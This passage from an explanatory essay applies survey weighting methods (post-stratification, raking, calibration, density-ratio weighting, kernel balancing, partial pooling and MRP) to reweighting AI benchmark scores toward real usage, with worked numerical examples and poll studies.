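| Matching | 7.5–7.9 | 6.0–7.3 |

Adding the political characteristics cut raking's average bias by 1.4 points. More complex methods, including the combinations, never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 people to 8,000 reduced raking's margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left its average bias at 6.3. The lowest average bias any method achieved, 6.0 points, was only about 30% below the original.

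The gains were largest on questions closely related to the new characteristics. Without weights, estimates of political engagement were off by 22.3 points. Demographics reduced that error by only 2.9 points, while the political characteristics reduced it to 10.6. Voter registration probably accounted for much of the improvement, since the share of registered voters in the samples was 19 points too high and registered voters are more likely to vote. Estimated turnout in 2014 was still 17 points too high. Some respondents may have said they voted when they hadn't, which weighting can't correct.

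Weighting made the estimates about personal finances worse. The panel members were poorer than the public but also better educated. Weighting on education gave more influence to people with less schooling, who tend to have lower incomes, so the weighted sample looked even poorer. Mercer and colleagues suggest adding a characteristic that measures people's economic situation directly.

The invented benchmark could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the staff mostly want short emails, which are easier than the benchmark's writing items, and model A would succeed on 75% of them instead of 50%. Its true success rate on the company's requests would be 74.5%. The plain score of 74% would be almost right because two errors would nearly cancel out, the benchmark having too few writing items and those items being too hard. Weighting by task would correct only the first error, so the weighted score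 of 62% would be far too low.

Gelman replied to the Pew study in a blog post, *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018). He agreed that the choice of data matters most, but argued that complex methods are valuable because they let an analyst adjust for more characteristics. With raking, the analyst either ignores combinations of characteristics or includes many of them and gets very noisy weights. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which Pew had not tested, can include more combinations because it estimates each cell with a model that shares information across cells.

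Mercer answered that MRP needs a separate model for every question, and a typical Pew survey has about 90. He also noted that methods able to detect combinations had done only marginally better than raking on pairs of characteristics. His first objection is weaker for benchmarks, which usually have one outcome per AI model. Gelman's argument therefore applies better to benchmarks than to Pew's surveys, if the evaluator knows how common each combination is in the target population.

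### Five estimates from one poll

In September 2016, Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave four outside teams the raw data from a Florida poll of 867 people. Gelman, who was on one of the teams, reports the results in *Trump +1 in Florida* (2016). His team put Trump ahead by 1 point. The other three put Clinton ahead by 4, 3 and 1 points, and the newspaper's own pollster also had her ahead by 1.

Gelman's explanation is that his team weighted on party registration. The sample contained more registered Democrats than the team expected among Florida's voters. The team based that expectation on the 2012 electorate, adjusted for likely changes, so it was partly a guess. The teams also had to decide who was likely to vote, so they disagreed about the target population as well as the characteristics to weight on. Trump won Florida, but one election isn't enough to judge whose choices were best.

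The spread is smaller than it looks because, as Gelman points out, a range of 5 points in the lead corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points, or about 1 point in each candidate's share. By comparison, the lead in a simple random sample of this size has a standard error of about 3.4 points. But the usual margin of error covers only chance variation in who was sampled, so readers of a single poll would not have known about the differences between analysts.

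Two evaluators who agree on every grade in the invented benchmark could likewise reach different results by weighting the items differently, with one reporting a 2-point lead for model A and the other a 6-point lead for model B. If they publish the results for each group, readers can at least apply their own weights.

### Characteristics of benchmark items

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) weights scores on a single characteristic, the family each puzzle belongs to. The paper corrects faults in Enigmata, a collection of puzzle tasks, which slightly changed the number of tasks in each family. To compare older scores with newer ones, it weights the old accuracy on each family by that family's number of tasks in the corrected set, leaving out crosswords. The paper calls the comparison approximate because the older models were not run on the corrected tasks.

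Their target was another test set, so they could simply count the tasks. An evaluator whose target is real use needs characteristics that can be recorded for both the items and the requests. These are the main candidates:

| Characteristic | A mismatch it could correct | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or task | Too many items of a kind that is cheap to grade | Each source of usage data has its own categories |
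| Language | Too many items in English | Some languages may have no items at all |
| Length | Too few long documents | The effect can differ greatly between models |
| Number of turns | Items that state the whole task in one message | The effect on success is unclear |
| Difficulty | Items chosen because models fail them | Nobody knows how difficult most real requests are |
| Stakes | Too few items where an error would be costly | Logs rarely record what an error cost |

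Weighting on all six characteristics, with three groups each, would divide the 1,000 items into 729 cells, so the company has to choose which characteristics to use. It can keep those for which the groups' shares of the items differ from their shares of the requests, and for which the models' results differ between groups.

The characteristics to weight on depend on which outcome the company cares about. In Slinko and colleagues' test, splitting a task into several messages had a consistent effect only on its cost, so the number of turns is worth weighting on when estimating cost, but perhaps not when estimating success. Stakes usually fit better as the size $s_j$ of a request, as in the dollar row of the earlier table, than as a characteristic to weight on, unless a model does better or worse when more is at stake.

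The choice of characteristics also depends on whether the company wants to know each model's success rate or only which model is better. In the second case, the outcome is the difference between the models. Model B leads by 10 points on both document questions and writing, so merging those groups would not affect the comparison. The merged groups would give scores of 68% for model A and 74% for model B, which are each 6 points too high, but model B's lead would still be 6 points.

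Writing style is another characteristic that could be used for weighting. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite the prompts of three benchmarks in the styles of 1,200 invented people, such as an elderly art lover or a restaurant owner who had not finished high school. The rewrites were meant to keep the content the same. On common-sense questions, one model, Qwen-3-32b, had an accuracy of 78% with the styles that suited models best and 73% with those that suited them worst. On data science code, its accuracy was 18% and 12%. Of the 14 invented people whose prompts most consistently led to poor results, nine had less than a high school education.

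These were a model's imitations, so they don't show how such people really write. No one knows what share of real requests is in each style, so style can't be used for weighting yet. On one benchmark about conversations, the styles that hurt one model's performance also strongly tended to hurt the others' (a correlation of 0.84). Style may therefore matter less for comparing models on that benchmark than for estimating their success rates.

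### Errors in the labels

A language model can sort the company's requests so that nobody has to sort them all by hand, but its mistakes change the weights. Suppose it recognises every coding request but also labels 10% of the other requests as coding. If the true share of coding is 20%, the measured share is 20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%, or 28%.

More generally, if $p$ is the true share of a category, $s$ the fraction of its requests that the labeller recognises, and $f$ the fraction of other requests that it wrongly includes, the measured share is

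$$m = p\,s + (1 - p)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

If people check a random sample of the labels, the company can estimate $s$ and $f$ and recover the true share, which here is (0.28 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.20. Without the correction, the mix would appear to be 28% coding, 27% document questions and 45% writing. Model A would score 63.8% and model B 68.2%, so model B's lead would shrink from 6 points to 4.4. The error is larger for rare categories. With the same error rate, a category that makes up 2% of requests would appear to make up almost 12%.

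Using the same labeller on the benchmark does not cancel the error. Only 20 in 28 requests labelled as coding (71%) are actually coding, but for benchmark items the figure would be 600 in 640 (94%), because coding makes up a larger share of the benchmark. The label would therefore describe a different mixture in each set, and model B's lead would be about 4.8 points, still short of 6.

Error rates vary widely between labelling models. Truong and colleagues needed a model to check whether each rewritten prompt still contained the answer to its question, so they tested eight models on 77 answers that they had deliberately made wrong. The best model accepted none of them and the worst accepted 35%. Two of the models, which had accepted 0% and 13%, then disagreed on about 15% of cases in the actual study. At least one of them was wrong in each of those cases, so a good result on a small, artificial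 test is only weak evidence that a model will label real data accurately. Sorting requests into many categories may be harder, as the disagreements between labelling models in Slinko and colleagues' study suggest.

Truong and colleagues recalculated their results with different proportions of the disputed cases, and the worst-performing styles stayed largely the same. The company could similarly compute its scores twice, using a different labeller each time. If model B wins both times, labelling errors probably don't affect the decision, although both labellers could make the same mistake.

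### Difficulty as a characteristic

By Little and Vartivarian's rule, difficulty is an excellent characteristic, because it predicts results so well. In the study of writing styles it could also have affected selection. The researchers discarded rewritten prompts that failed the check or that the rewriting model had refused to produce. If difficult prompts failed more often, the remaining set would be too easy. The researchers corrected for this with post-stratification:

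1. They averaged ten models' results on each original prompt.
2. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorted the prompts into ten groups with similar averages.
3. For each model, they computed the average result on the surviving rewritten prompts in each group.
4. They combined the ten averages, weighting each group by its share of the original benchmark.

Suppose that half of a benchmark's prompts are easy and half are hard, but 60% of the remaining prompts are easy. A model that gets 90% of the easy prompts and 40% of the hard ones right scores 70% on the remaining prompts. Post-stratification lowers this to 65% by weighting the easy and hard groups equally.

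This is a sound use of models' own scores. The target was the original benchmark, so the researchers knew the difficulty of every prompt in it and each group's exact share. They also measured difficulty on the original prompts and performance on the rewritten ones, so a prompt that looked hard because several models were unlucky was tested again.

The company, by contrast, has no scores for its staff's requests. To find out how many are hard, it would have to run models on a random sample of them and grade the results. If it did that with models A and B, it could average those grades and would not need the benchmark. Measuring difficulty this way makes more sense if the company grades a few older models once and uses the resulting shares of easy and hard requests to weight the benchmark for every new model.

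That would work only if the same items are hard for the new models. A model that solves nearly everything the older ones failed would do equally well in all the groups, and weighting would have no effect. Average difficulty can also hide differences between models. In the running example, the two models' average score is 75% on coding and 75% on document questions, so grouping by difficulty alone would put both tasks in the same group. Weighting on difficulty would then give 63.3% for model A and 66.7% for model B, a lead of 3.3 points instead of 6. Weighting on both task and difficulty would avoid this.

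An alternative is to rate difficulty without using any model's results, for instance by estimating how long a task would take a skilled person. Someone would have to rate items and requests in the same way. If a language model does the rating, its errors will distort the difficulty shares, just as they do for topics.

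## Calculating the weights

The method for calculating weights depends on how much the evaluator knows about the target population. A cell is a group of items that share the same values on every characteristic used for weighting, such as all coding items in English. If the evaluator knows each cell's share of the target, they can calculate each weight with a single division. If some shares are missing, or there are too few items to fill every cell, the evaluator can use several other methods, which don't all give the same score.

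### Post-stratification

The post-stratification weight is the ratio of target share to benchmark share that made each of the company's writing items count five times:

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{n_g/n}.$$

Suppose models A and B have also attempted a second benchmark, with 500 coding items, 300 maths items and 200 writing items. A publisher wants to use this benchmark to choose between the models. The publisher's requests are 20% coding, 10% maths and 70% writing.

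| Task group | Share of benchmark | Share of real use | Weight | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 90% | 70% |
| Maths | 30% | 10% | 0.333 | 80% | 70% |
| Writing | 20% | 70% | 3.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Plain average | | | | 81% | 72% |
| Weighted average | | | | 68% | 77% |

Model A has 450 correct answers on coding, 240 on maths and 120 on writing, for a total of 810 out of 1,000. After weighting, these count as 180, 80 and 420, for a total of 680. Model B's total rises from 720 to 770, so it now leads model A by nine percentage points instead of trailing by nine.

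The weights depend only on the items and the requests, so the publisher can reuse them for any other model. But weights this unequal make both scores less precise, and the formula doesn't work for a cell that has requests but no items.

### Raking when only separate shares are available

A university also wants to use the second benchmark, weighting it by language as well as task. It knows that 30% of its requests are about coding and 50% are in English, but it hasn't counted how many are both. If we group maths and writing as general items, the benchmark has 450 coding items in English and 50 in other languages, and 350 general items in English and 150 in other languages.

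Raking needs only the two separate shares:

1. Multiply the coding items by 300/500 and the general items by 700/500. The task shares are now right, but English makes up 76% of the total.
2. Multiply the English items by 500/760 and the others by 500/240. The language shares are now right, but coding has slipped to 24%.
3. Repeat both steps until the numbers stop changing.

| | Coding, English | Coding, other | General, English | General, other |
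|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the benchmark | 450 | 50 | 350 | 150 |
| After step 1 | 270 | 30 | 490 | 210 |
| After step 2 | 177.6 | 62.5 | 322.4 | 437.5 |
| After a second round | 213.8 | 81.1 | 286.2 | 418.9 |
| At the end, about | 217 | 83 | 283 | 417 |

An English coding item therefore gets a weight of 217/450, or 0.48, and a general item in another language gets 417/150, or 2.78.

W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan proposed this procedure in 1940 for fitting sample data to census totals. Devaud and Tillé (2019), in *Deville and Särndal's calibration*, found the same method in a 1912 paper by Yule. Fienberg, in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, later gave a simple geometric proof that the steps converge. In practice, people have often stopped after two rounds, which in this example would leave coding at 29.5% instead of 30%.

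Raking can make sense even when figures for the combinations exist. *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling* (Deville and Särndal, 1990) mentions a French employment survey of about 130,000 people. Its estimates of the share in each occupation, age group and level of education were excellent, but those for combinations of any two were only modestly precise, so the statisticians treated the separate shares as true and left the combinations out. Similarly, an evaluator who has labelled a few hundred requests by hand has a usable estimate of the share about coding, but a poor estimate of the share that are about coding and written in Finnish.

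### The association that raking keeps

Nothing in the university's two shares says how task and language go together. Raking takes that from the benchmark. Among the benchmark's coding items, English outnumbers other languages by 9 to 1, and among its general items by 7 to 3. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the odds ratio, a measure of how strongly coding goes with English:

$$\frac{450 \times 150}{50 \times 350} = 3.86.$$

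The odds ratio is still 3.86 after raking. Each step multiplies a whole row or column by one number, which cancels because it appears once in the numerator of the odds ratio and once in the denominator.

Keeping the odds ratio is correct if the benchmark over- or under-represents each cell by a task factor times a language factor. Ben-Michael and colleagues trace this link between raking and the chance of selection to Little and Wu (1991), whose *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins* compared raking with three other ways of filling in such a table. A benchmark would break the condition if its author had the general items translated but left the coding items in English, because coding items in other languages would then be scarcer than the two factors imply.

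Suppose that the university's coding requests are no more likely to be in English than its other requests. The true cells would then be 150, 150, 350 and 350, with an odds ratio of 1. Suppose also that model A's 90% on coding combines 94% on the English items with 54% on those in other languages, and that it would get 72% of the university's general requests right in any language. Its score with the raked weights is 75.3%, but its true success rate on the university's requests would be 72.6%, because raking gives too little weight to coding in other languages, where model A is weak.

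The error would disappear if model A lost the same number of points in other languages on both kinds of task. Its average would then depend only on the two separate shares, which raking gets right. Ben-Michael and colleagues say raking often works well in surveys for this reason, since combinations of characteristics usually matter less than the characteristics themselves. It isn't clear that this also holds for AI models, but the evaluator can check by comparing the model's results in the four cells.

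### Calibration as a minimum-distance problem

Post-stratification and raking both adjust the starting weights so that the weighted sample reproduces known population totals. Many sets of weights would do this, so Deville and Särndal proposed choosing the set closest to the starting weights. They called the general method calibration, and according to Devaud and Tillé, almost all surveys in official statistics now use it.

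Let $d_k$ be the starting weight of unit $k$, $w_k$ its new weight, $\mathbf{x}_k$ a list of its characteristics and $\mathbf{t}$ the list of population totals for those characteristics. With the simplest measure of distance, the problem is

$$\min_{w} \sum_{k} \frac{(w_k - d_k)^2}{2\,d_k} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k} w_k\,\mathbf{x}_k = \mathbf{t}.$$

The constraint requires the weighted sample to give exactly the right answer for every characteristic whose total is known. The solution is

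$$w_k = d_k\,(1 + \mathbf{x}_k^{\top}\boldsymbol{\lambda}),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\lambda}$ holds one adjustment for each characteristic, chosen to satisfy the constraint.

In a survey, $d_k$ is one over the inclusion probability. For a benchmark, the evaluator can set $d_k$ to 1 for every item. For the university, $\mathbf{x}_k$ would contain a 1 for every item, an indicator for coding and an indicator for a language other than English, and the corresponding totals would be 1,000, 300 and 500. The resulting weight is 0.88 for a general item in English, with 0.45 subtracted for coding and 1.73 added for another language. The weighted totals are 192 for coding items in English, 108 for coding items in other languages, 308 for general items in English and 392 for general items in other languages.

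These differ from the raked cells, although both sets match the university's shares exactly. To get raking, one replaces the distance with

$$\sum_k \left[ w_k \log\frac{w_k}{d_k} - w_k + d_k \right],$$

which leads to $w_k = d_k\,e^{\mathbf{x}_k^{\top}\boldsymbol{\lambda}}$. The adjustments now multiply each other instead of adding up, and so the odds ratio survives. With the squared distance it falls to 2.26. Deming and Stephan themselves seem to have mixed up the two. According to Deville and Särndal, they wrote down the equations for the squared distance and then proposed raking, apparently in the belief that it solved them. Deming noted the difference in 1943.

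Post-stratification is the case where $\mathbf{x}_k$ records only unit $k$'s cell. Both distances then give the same weights, because all units in a cell have their weights multiplied by the same factor, and the cell's total determines that factor.

Squared distance has the drawback that weights can be negative. Take a school where 10% of requests are about coding and 20% are in English:

| | Coding, English | Coding, other | General, English | General, other |
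|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell total, squared distance | −66 | 166 | 266 | 634 |
| Cell total, raking | 45 | 55 | 155 | 745 |
| Weight, squared distance | −0.15 | 3.32 | 0.76 | 4.23 |
| Weight, raking | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.44 | 4.96 |

The first set of weights gives English coding items a negative weight, so a model's score would fall each time it got one right. Raking can't produce negative weights, but it can produce very large ones, and even in this example its largest weight is higher than the largest in the first set. Deville and Särndal also describe distance functions that keep every weight between limits set by the user. If the limits are too tight, there may be no solution.

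They proved that all of these distances give estimates with the same variance in large samples, and they recommend choosing mainly by whether the weights look sensible. The proof applies to probability samples, where the starting weights are already nearly right and the adjustments shrink as the sample grows. Benchmark weights may have to move from 1 to 3.5 however many items there are, so two distances can give different scores even on a large benchmark. For the university, model A would score 74.3% with the squared distance and 75.3% with raking. Both scores are too high because both methods lack the information about combinations.

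### The link to regression

The weights from the squared distance give the same estimate as a regression. For the university, the evaluator would fit an equation that predicts model A's results on the 1,000 items from task and language. The best fit is 75.6% for a general item in English, plus 15.6 points for coding and minus 12 points for another language. Applying the equation to the university's shares gives

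$$75.6 + 0.3 \times 15.6 - 0.5 \times 12 = 74.3\%,$$

exactly the score that the calibrated weights produced. In a survey with unequal starting weights, the estimate also includes a correction for the equation's errors on the people in the sample.

Calibration therefore removes as much of the bias as an equation of that form can explain, and here the equation has no term for coding in other languages. The negative weights arise because a fitted straight line can be extended to combinations that hardly occur in the sample.

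The advantage of weights over a regression is that calculating them doesn't require the results. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (Ferreira, 2025) describes how national statistical offices use one set of weights for all their estimates, which saves work and keeps the published figures consistent with one another. A single set of weights for a leaderboard would likewise treat every model the same way.

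Ferreira also discusses regression trees, which repeatedly split a sample into groups with similar outcomes. The final groups can serve as cells for post-stratification, so the analyst doesn't have to cross every characteristic with every other. A tree grown on model A's results might produce different cells from one grown on model B's. To keep the weights the same for both, an evaluator could grow the tree on the results of older models.

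### Weights from an estimated chance of selection

Length in words, or the wording of a prompt, doesn't divide naturally into cells. For such features an evaluator can estimate how much more common each kind of prompt is among real requests than in the benchmark. If $p(x)$ is the density of prompts with features $x$ among requests and $q(x)$ their density among the items, the weight is the density ratio

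$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

With groups instead of continuous features, this is the post-stratification formula again.

Researchers can estimate the ratio without estimating either density, as Pew Research Center did for the propensity weighting in its test of opt-in surveys. Pew combined the survey's respondents and a detailed file representing the population into one dataset, then used a statistical model to estimate the probability that each person came from the file rather than the survey. Each respondent's weight was that probability divided by the estimated probability of coming from the survey.

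The publisher could do the same by mixing the 1,000 items with 1,000 of its own requests. The mix would contain 500 coding items and 200 coding requests, so a coding prompt would have a 2 in 7 chance of being a request and a 5 in 7 chance of being an item. Dividing the first chance by the second gives 0.4, the weight found earlier. For writing, the chances are 7 in 9 and 2 in 9, so the weight is 3.5. If the two sets differ in size, the publisher has to multiply each result by the number of items divided by the number of requests.

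If a model trained to separate benchmark items from real requests is given other features besides task, it will rely on the ones that separate them best. One such feature might be a line telling the AI model to answer with a single letter, which appears in many benchmark items and almost no real requests. The few items without that line would then get huge weights, even if the line made no difference to the results. This is the harmful case in Little and Vartivarian's table. An evaluator can reduce the problem by leaving out features that describe only format.

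Propensity weighting also doesn't guarantee that the weighted sample will match the population exactly on any characteristic. Pew therefore tried raking the propensity weights so that the sample matched the population on each characteristic separately.

### Predicting scores on a new code benchmark

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, used density ratios to predict how well a model would do on one code benchmark from its results on another. Such predictions are useful because writing tests for a new benchmark takes a lot of work. BigCodeBench, one of the two collections in the study, needed more than 5,000 handwritten tests. The other collection combined the HumanEval benchmark with seven of its variants.

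The method takes these steps:

1. BERT, an older language model, turns every prompt in both collections into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Two neural networks, one for each collection, learn how densely the prompts lie in different regions of that space.
3. Each old prompt gets a weight, its estimated density in the new collection divided by its estimated density in the old one.
4. Weights above the 90th percentile are cut down to that level, so that a few prompts can't dominate.
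5. The weighted average of the model's scores on the old prompts is the prediction for the new ones.

Shi and colleagues tested four CodeLlama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 992 prompts from the HumanEval family and 1,140 from BigCodeBench. They predicted each collection's scores from the other's. For CodeBLEU, which measures how similar the model's code is to a reference solution, the average error was 1.1 points on a scale of 100, and the largest was 1.9. For the share of problems solved on the first attempt, they tested only the smallest model, and the errors were 2.2 and 2.1 points.

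Errors of 1 or 2 points are hard to judge because the study doesn't report how far off the old benchmark's plain average would have been. Its results for linear regression, one of the methods it compared, give a strong hint. Regression was wrong by −0.5, −2.2, −3.4 and 0.9 points for the four models in one direction, and by the same amounts with opposite signs in the other. A plain average would produce exactly this pattern, since the gap between two averages only changes sign when they swap places. If these were the plain average's errors, they averaged about 1.7 points in size, weighting reduced that by about 0.6 points, and the two collections were too similar to be much of a test.

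The improvement also depends on the settings. Shi and colleagues tried four other cut-offs for the largest weights, and each gave an average error between 2.2 and 2.8 points, probably worse than the plain average's. They chose the 90th-percentile cut-off after seeing these errors, which someone with a new benchmark couldn't do. When they used random subsets of only 100 prompts, some errors exceeded 10 points and one reached 17. The paper also has smaller problems, such as two tables that assign the same errors to different models.

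A more basic problem is that the method reweights grades from the old benchmark. If the new benchmark's tests are stricter, a model will score lower on it even when the prompts are identical, and no weighting of prompts can predict that. The study shows that learned density ratios can be calculated for benchmark items, but it is weak evidence that they predict scores better than a plain average.

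### Approximate balance on many features

Another approach is to calibrate on many more features than usual but accept an approximate match on most of them. *kpop* (Hartman, Hazlett and Sterbenz, 2021) illustrates the need for the extra features with an invented population in which half the people are women, and half of the women and half of the men have degrees. Support for a policy is 80% among women with degrees and 20% among everyone else, so overall support is 35%. A sample has the same shares of women and graduates as the population, but three quarters of its women have degrees and only a quarter of its men do, so support in the sample is 42.5%. Raking on sex and education changes nothing, because both shares already match.

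Their method, kernel balancing, compares people instead of counting characteristics. A function called a kernel gives each pair of people a similarity of

$$k(i,j) = e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / b},$$

where $\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$ is the distance between their characteristics and $b$ sets how quickly similarity falls off. In the example, two people who match on both characteristics have a similarity of 1, those who differ on one have 0.37, and those who differ on both have 0.14. The average similarity to a woman with a degree is 0.47 in the population but 0.52 in the sample, which reveals that the sample has too many people like her. Weights of 2/3 for women with degrees and men without them, and 2 for everyone else, bring the average similarity to every type of person to 0.47. The estimate becomes 35%.

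Post-stratification on the four cells would give the same answer. The kernel is useful when there are too many cells to post-stratify on, because it accounts for combinations without needing a list of them. An exact match on similarity to every member of a large sample is usually impossible, so the method matches the main patterns in the similarities, choosing the number of patterns that minimises the worst-case bias.

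Hartman and colleagues tested it on a Pew poll of 2,052 people from before the 2016 election, using ten characteristics. The target was a larger survey in which Hillary Clinton led by 2.48 points:

| Weighting | Clinton's lead in points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.19 |
| Calibration on basic demographics and party | 6.49 |
| The same, with education | 3.04 |
| Calibration on all ten characteristics | 4.31 |
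| Kernel balancing | 2.50 |
| Kernel balancing, with some or all shares matched first | 2.95 to 3.19 |

The estimate from ordinary calibration moved by several points depending on which characteristics were included, and adding the last few made it worse. Kernel balancing gave a steadier estimate but a less precise one. Its weights made the poll as precise as one with 789 equally weighted respondents, compared with 1,101 for calibration on all ten characteristics.

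However, the test was easier than a real poll. To avoid the problem of voters changing their minds, the researchers replaced each person's answer with a prediction based on the same characteristics they were weighting on, so nothing outside those characteristics could cause bias. In a separate simulation, where votes depended on a fairly simple set of characteristics, ordinary calibration on all the variables had less bias and less error than kernel balancing alone. The reason to use kernel balancing is that it protects against a bad choice of characteristics and combinations, but someone who already knows the right ones may do better without it.

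Multilevel calibration, the method that Ben-Michael and colleagues propose, handles combinations more explicitly. It matches every separate characteristic exactly, as raking does, and then chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{k \ge 2} \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\,(\text{mismatch on combinations of } k \text{ characteristics})^2 + \sum_i w_i^2.$$

The last term keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. Each $\lambda_k$ sets how much mismatch to tolerate. If they are all very large, the combinations have almost no effect and only the separate shares matter. As they approach zero, the result approaches post-stratification, provided no cell is empty. In the university's case, the total weight on English coding items would move from 192 towards the true figure of 150.

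Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to their 2016 poll, matching combinations of up to six characteristics. Pairs of characteristics matched the population much better than with raking, but the gains were smaller for larger combinations. The weighted poll had the precision of 1,099 equally weighted respondents, compared with 1,431 after raking. In their simulations, matching pairs reduced the total error because the fall in bias outweighed the loss of precision. Adding combinations of three and four did not reduce the total error further.

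If benchmarks behave like polls, an evaluator should match pairs such as task and language before trying finer adjustments. Multilevel calibration requires the share of requests in each combination, and kernel balancing requires the characteristics of individual requests. The company, the publisher and the university could get both from their own records. An outside evaluator who has only separate shares for task and language, like those in the AI companies' usage reports, would have to use raking.

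## Estimating groups that have few items

An evaluator who knows every cell's share of real use may still have too few items to fill the cells. Ten topics, eight languages and three levels of difficulty make 10 × 8 × 3 = 240 cells, so a benchmark of 1,000 items averages about four per cell. Real benchmarks spread their items less evenly. If 800 of the items are in English, the other seven languages have 200 items for 210 cells, and at least 10 cells are empty.

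Post-stratification can't use empty cells, and a cell with one item has an average of either 0% or 100%. If that cell makes up 2% of real requests, that one answer moves the weighted score by 2 points, 20 times as much as it moves the plain average.

### Merging cells

The simplest remedy is to merge cells. Putting the seven other languages into one group, for instance, reduces the 240 cells to 60. The drawback is that the items inside a merged cell keep the benchmark's proportions. If cells $g$ and $h$ are merged, the score is too high by

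$$(P_g + P_h)\,(a - b)\,(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y}_h),$$

where $a$ is cell $g$'s share of the merged cell's items and $b$ is its share of the merged cell's requests. This is why merging document questions and writing made model A's score 6 points too high for the company. Document questions are 75% of the merged items but only 37.5% of the merged requests, and model A does 20 points better on them than on writing, so the error is 0.8 × 0.375 × 20 = 6 points.

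Merging two cells does no harm if their sizes relative to each other are the same in the benchmark as in real use, or if the model does equally well on both. But the evaluator can't judge the second condition from a few items. With four items, a cell's average has a standard error of about 23 points, so the model's true performance on two cells may be very different even if their averages are similar. Older models' results on similar items can help the evaluator judge whether the cells differ.

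### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between merging two cells, which treats them as identical, and estimating them separately, which treats them as unrelated. It comes from small area estimation, the branch of survey statistics that deals with places or groups that have few respondents in a large survey.

Suppose a model gets 70% of a benchmark right, but 9 out of 10 in one cell. Its true success rate in that cell could be well above 70%, or it could have been lucky. The best estimate depends on two variances:

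- The between-cell variance measures how much the true success rates differ between cells. Suppose it is 0.01, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 points.
- The sampling variance measures how much a ten-item average varies by chance. Here it is about 0.7 × 0.3/10 = 0.021.

If $\sigma^2$ is the between-cell variance and $d$ the sampling variance, the estimate is

$$\gamma \times \text{cell average} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{overall mean}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d}.$$

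In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.01/0.031, or 0.32, so the estimate is 0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.70, or about 0.76. The more items a cell has, the closer the estimate stays to the cell's own average:

| Items in the cell | Correct | Weight on the cell's own average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 71% |
| 10 | 9 | 32% | 76% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% | 87% |

The variance between cells has to be estimated from the data. If the averages of many ten-item cells have a variance of 0.031, and chance accounts for 0.021 of it, the remaining 0.01 is the estimated variance due to real differences between cells.

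With these variances, the typical error for a ten-item cell is about 14 points if the evaluator uses the cell's own average, 10 points with the overall mean and 8 points with the compromise. These are averages over all cells, and the error can be larger in unusual ones. If the model's true success rate in the cell is 90%, the compromise will be about 14 points too low on average. This error matters for weighting because a cell with few items can have a large share of real use. If this cell made up half of the target, its error alone would lower the overall score by 7 points.

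### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

The overall mean is a crude guide to a cell of hard legal questions in Finnish. The model's results on other legal questions, other Finnish items and other hard items say more. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, used this kind of information to estimate far more cells than earlier methods could. This was the origin of MRP, the method that Gelman brought up in his reply to the Pew study. For the 240 cells it would work like this:

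1. Find each cell's share of real requests, $P_c$.
2. Fit a regression that predicts success on an item from its topic, language and difficulty, with partial pooling for each topic, language and level of difficulty.
3. Use the regression to estimate the success rate in every cell, including the empty ones.
4. Average the 240 estimates, weighting each by $P_c$.

The regression in step 2 works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. For topic $t$, language $l$ and difficulty $k$, the equation is

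$$\log\frac{\theta_{tlk}}{1-\theta_{tlk}} = \alpha + a_t + b_l + c_k.$$

The ten values of $a_t$ come from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance estimated from the data. The adjustments for language and difficulty have distributions of the same kind. The estimate for a language with few items therefore stays close to the average across languages. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.85, which corresponds to a success rate of 70%, and the adjustments are −0.2 for law, −0.5 for Finnish and −0.4 for hard items. The estimated log-odds of success on hard legal questions in Finnish are then −0.25, a success rate of 44%, even if the benchmark contains no such question.

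This equation has 21 adjustments instead of 240 separate averages because it assumes that Finnish adds the same difficulty to a legal question as to a coding question. The university's benchmark would violate this assumption, since model A was much weaker in other languages on coding items but not on general items. An evaluator can add terms for combinations such as topic and language, again with partial pooling, so that a combination's estimate departs from the simpler equation only as far as its items justify.

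Gelman and Little tested their method on American pre-election polls, comparing its estimates for each state with the election results. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, did the same for the 1988 and 1992 elections and added the region of the country to the model.

### A poll of Xbox players

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) ran a much harder test in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*. They polled Xbox users during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. Mitt Romney lost the election, but the raw answers had pointed to a landslide in his favor.

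The researchers divided people by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote into 176,256 cells, which had fewer than two respondents each on average. One regression estimated the chance that a person in each cell supported either of the two main candidates, and a second estimated the chance that such a supporter preferred Barack Obama. Both regressions also used the state's 2008 election result. The researchers took each cell's share of the population from the 2008 exit polls.

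| Estimate on the day before the election | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Obama's national share of the two-party vote | 0.6 |
| His share in the 50 states and Washington, D.C. | 2.5 on average (median 1.8) |
| His share in single groups, such as women | Median 1.5 |
| His share in 149 combinations, such as women over 65 | Median 2.4 |

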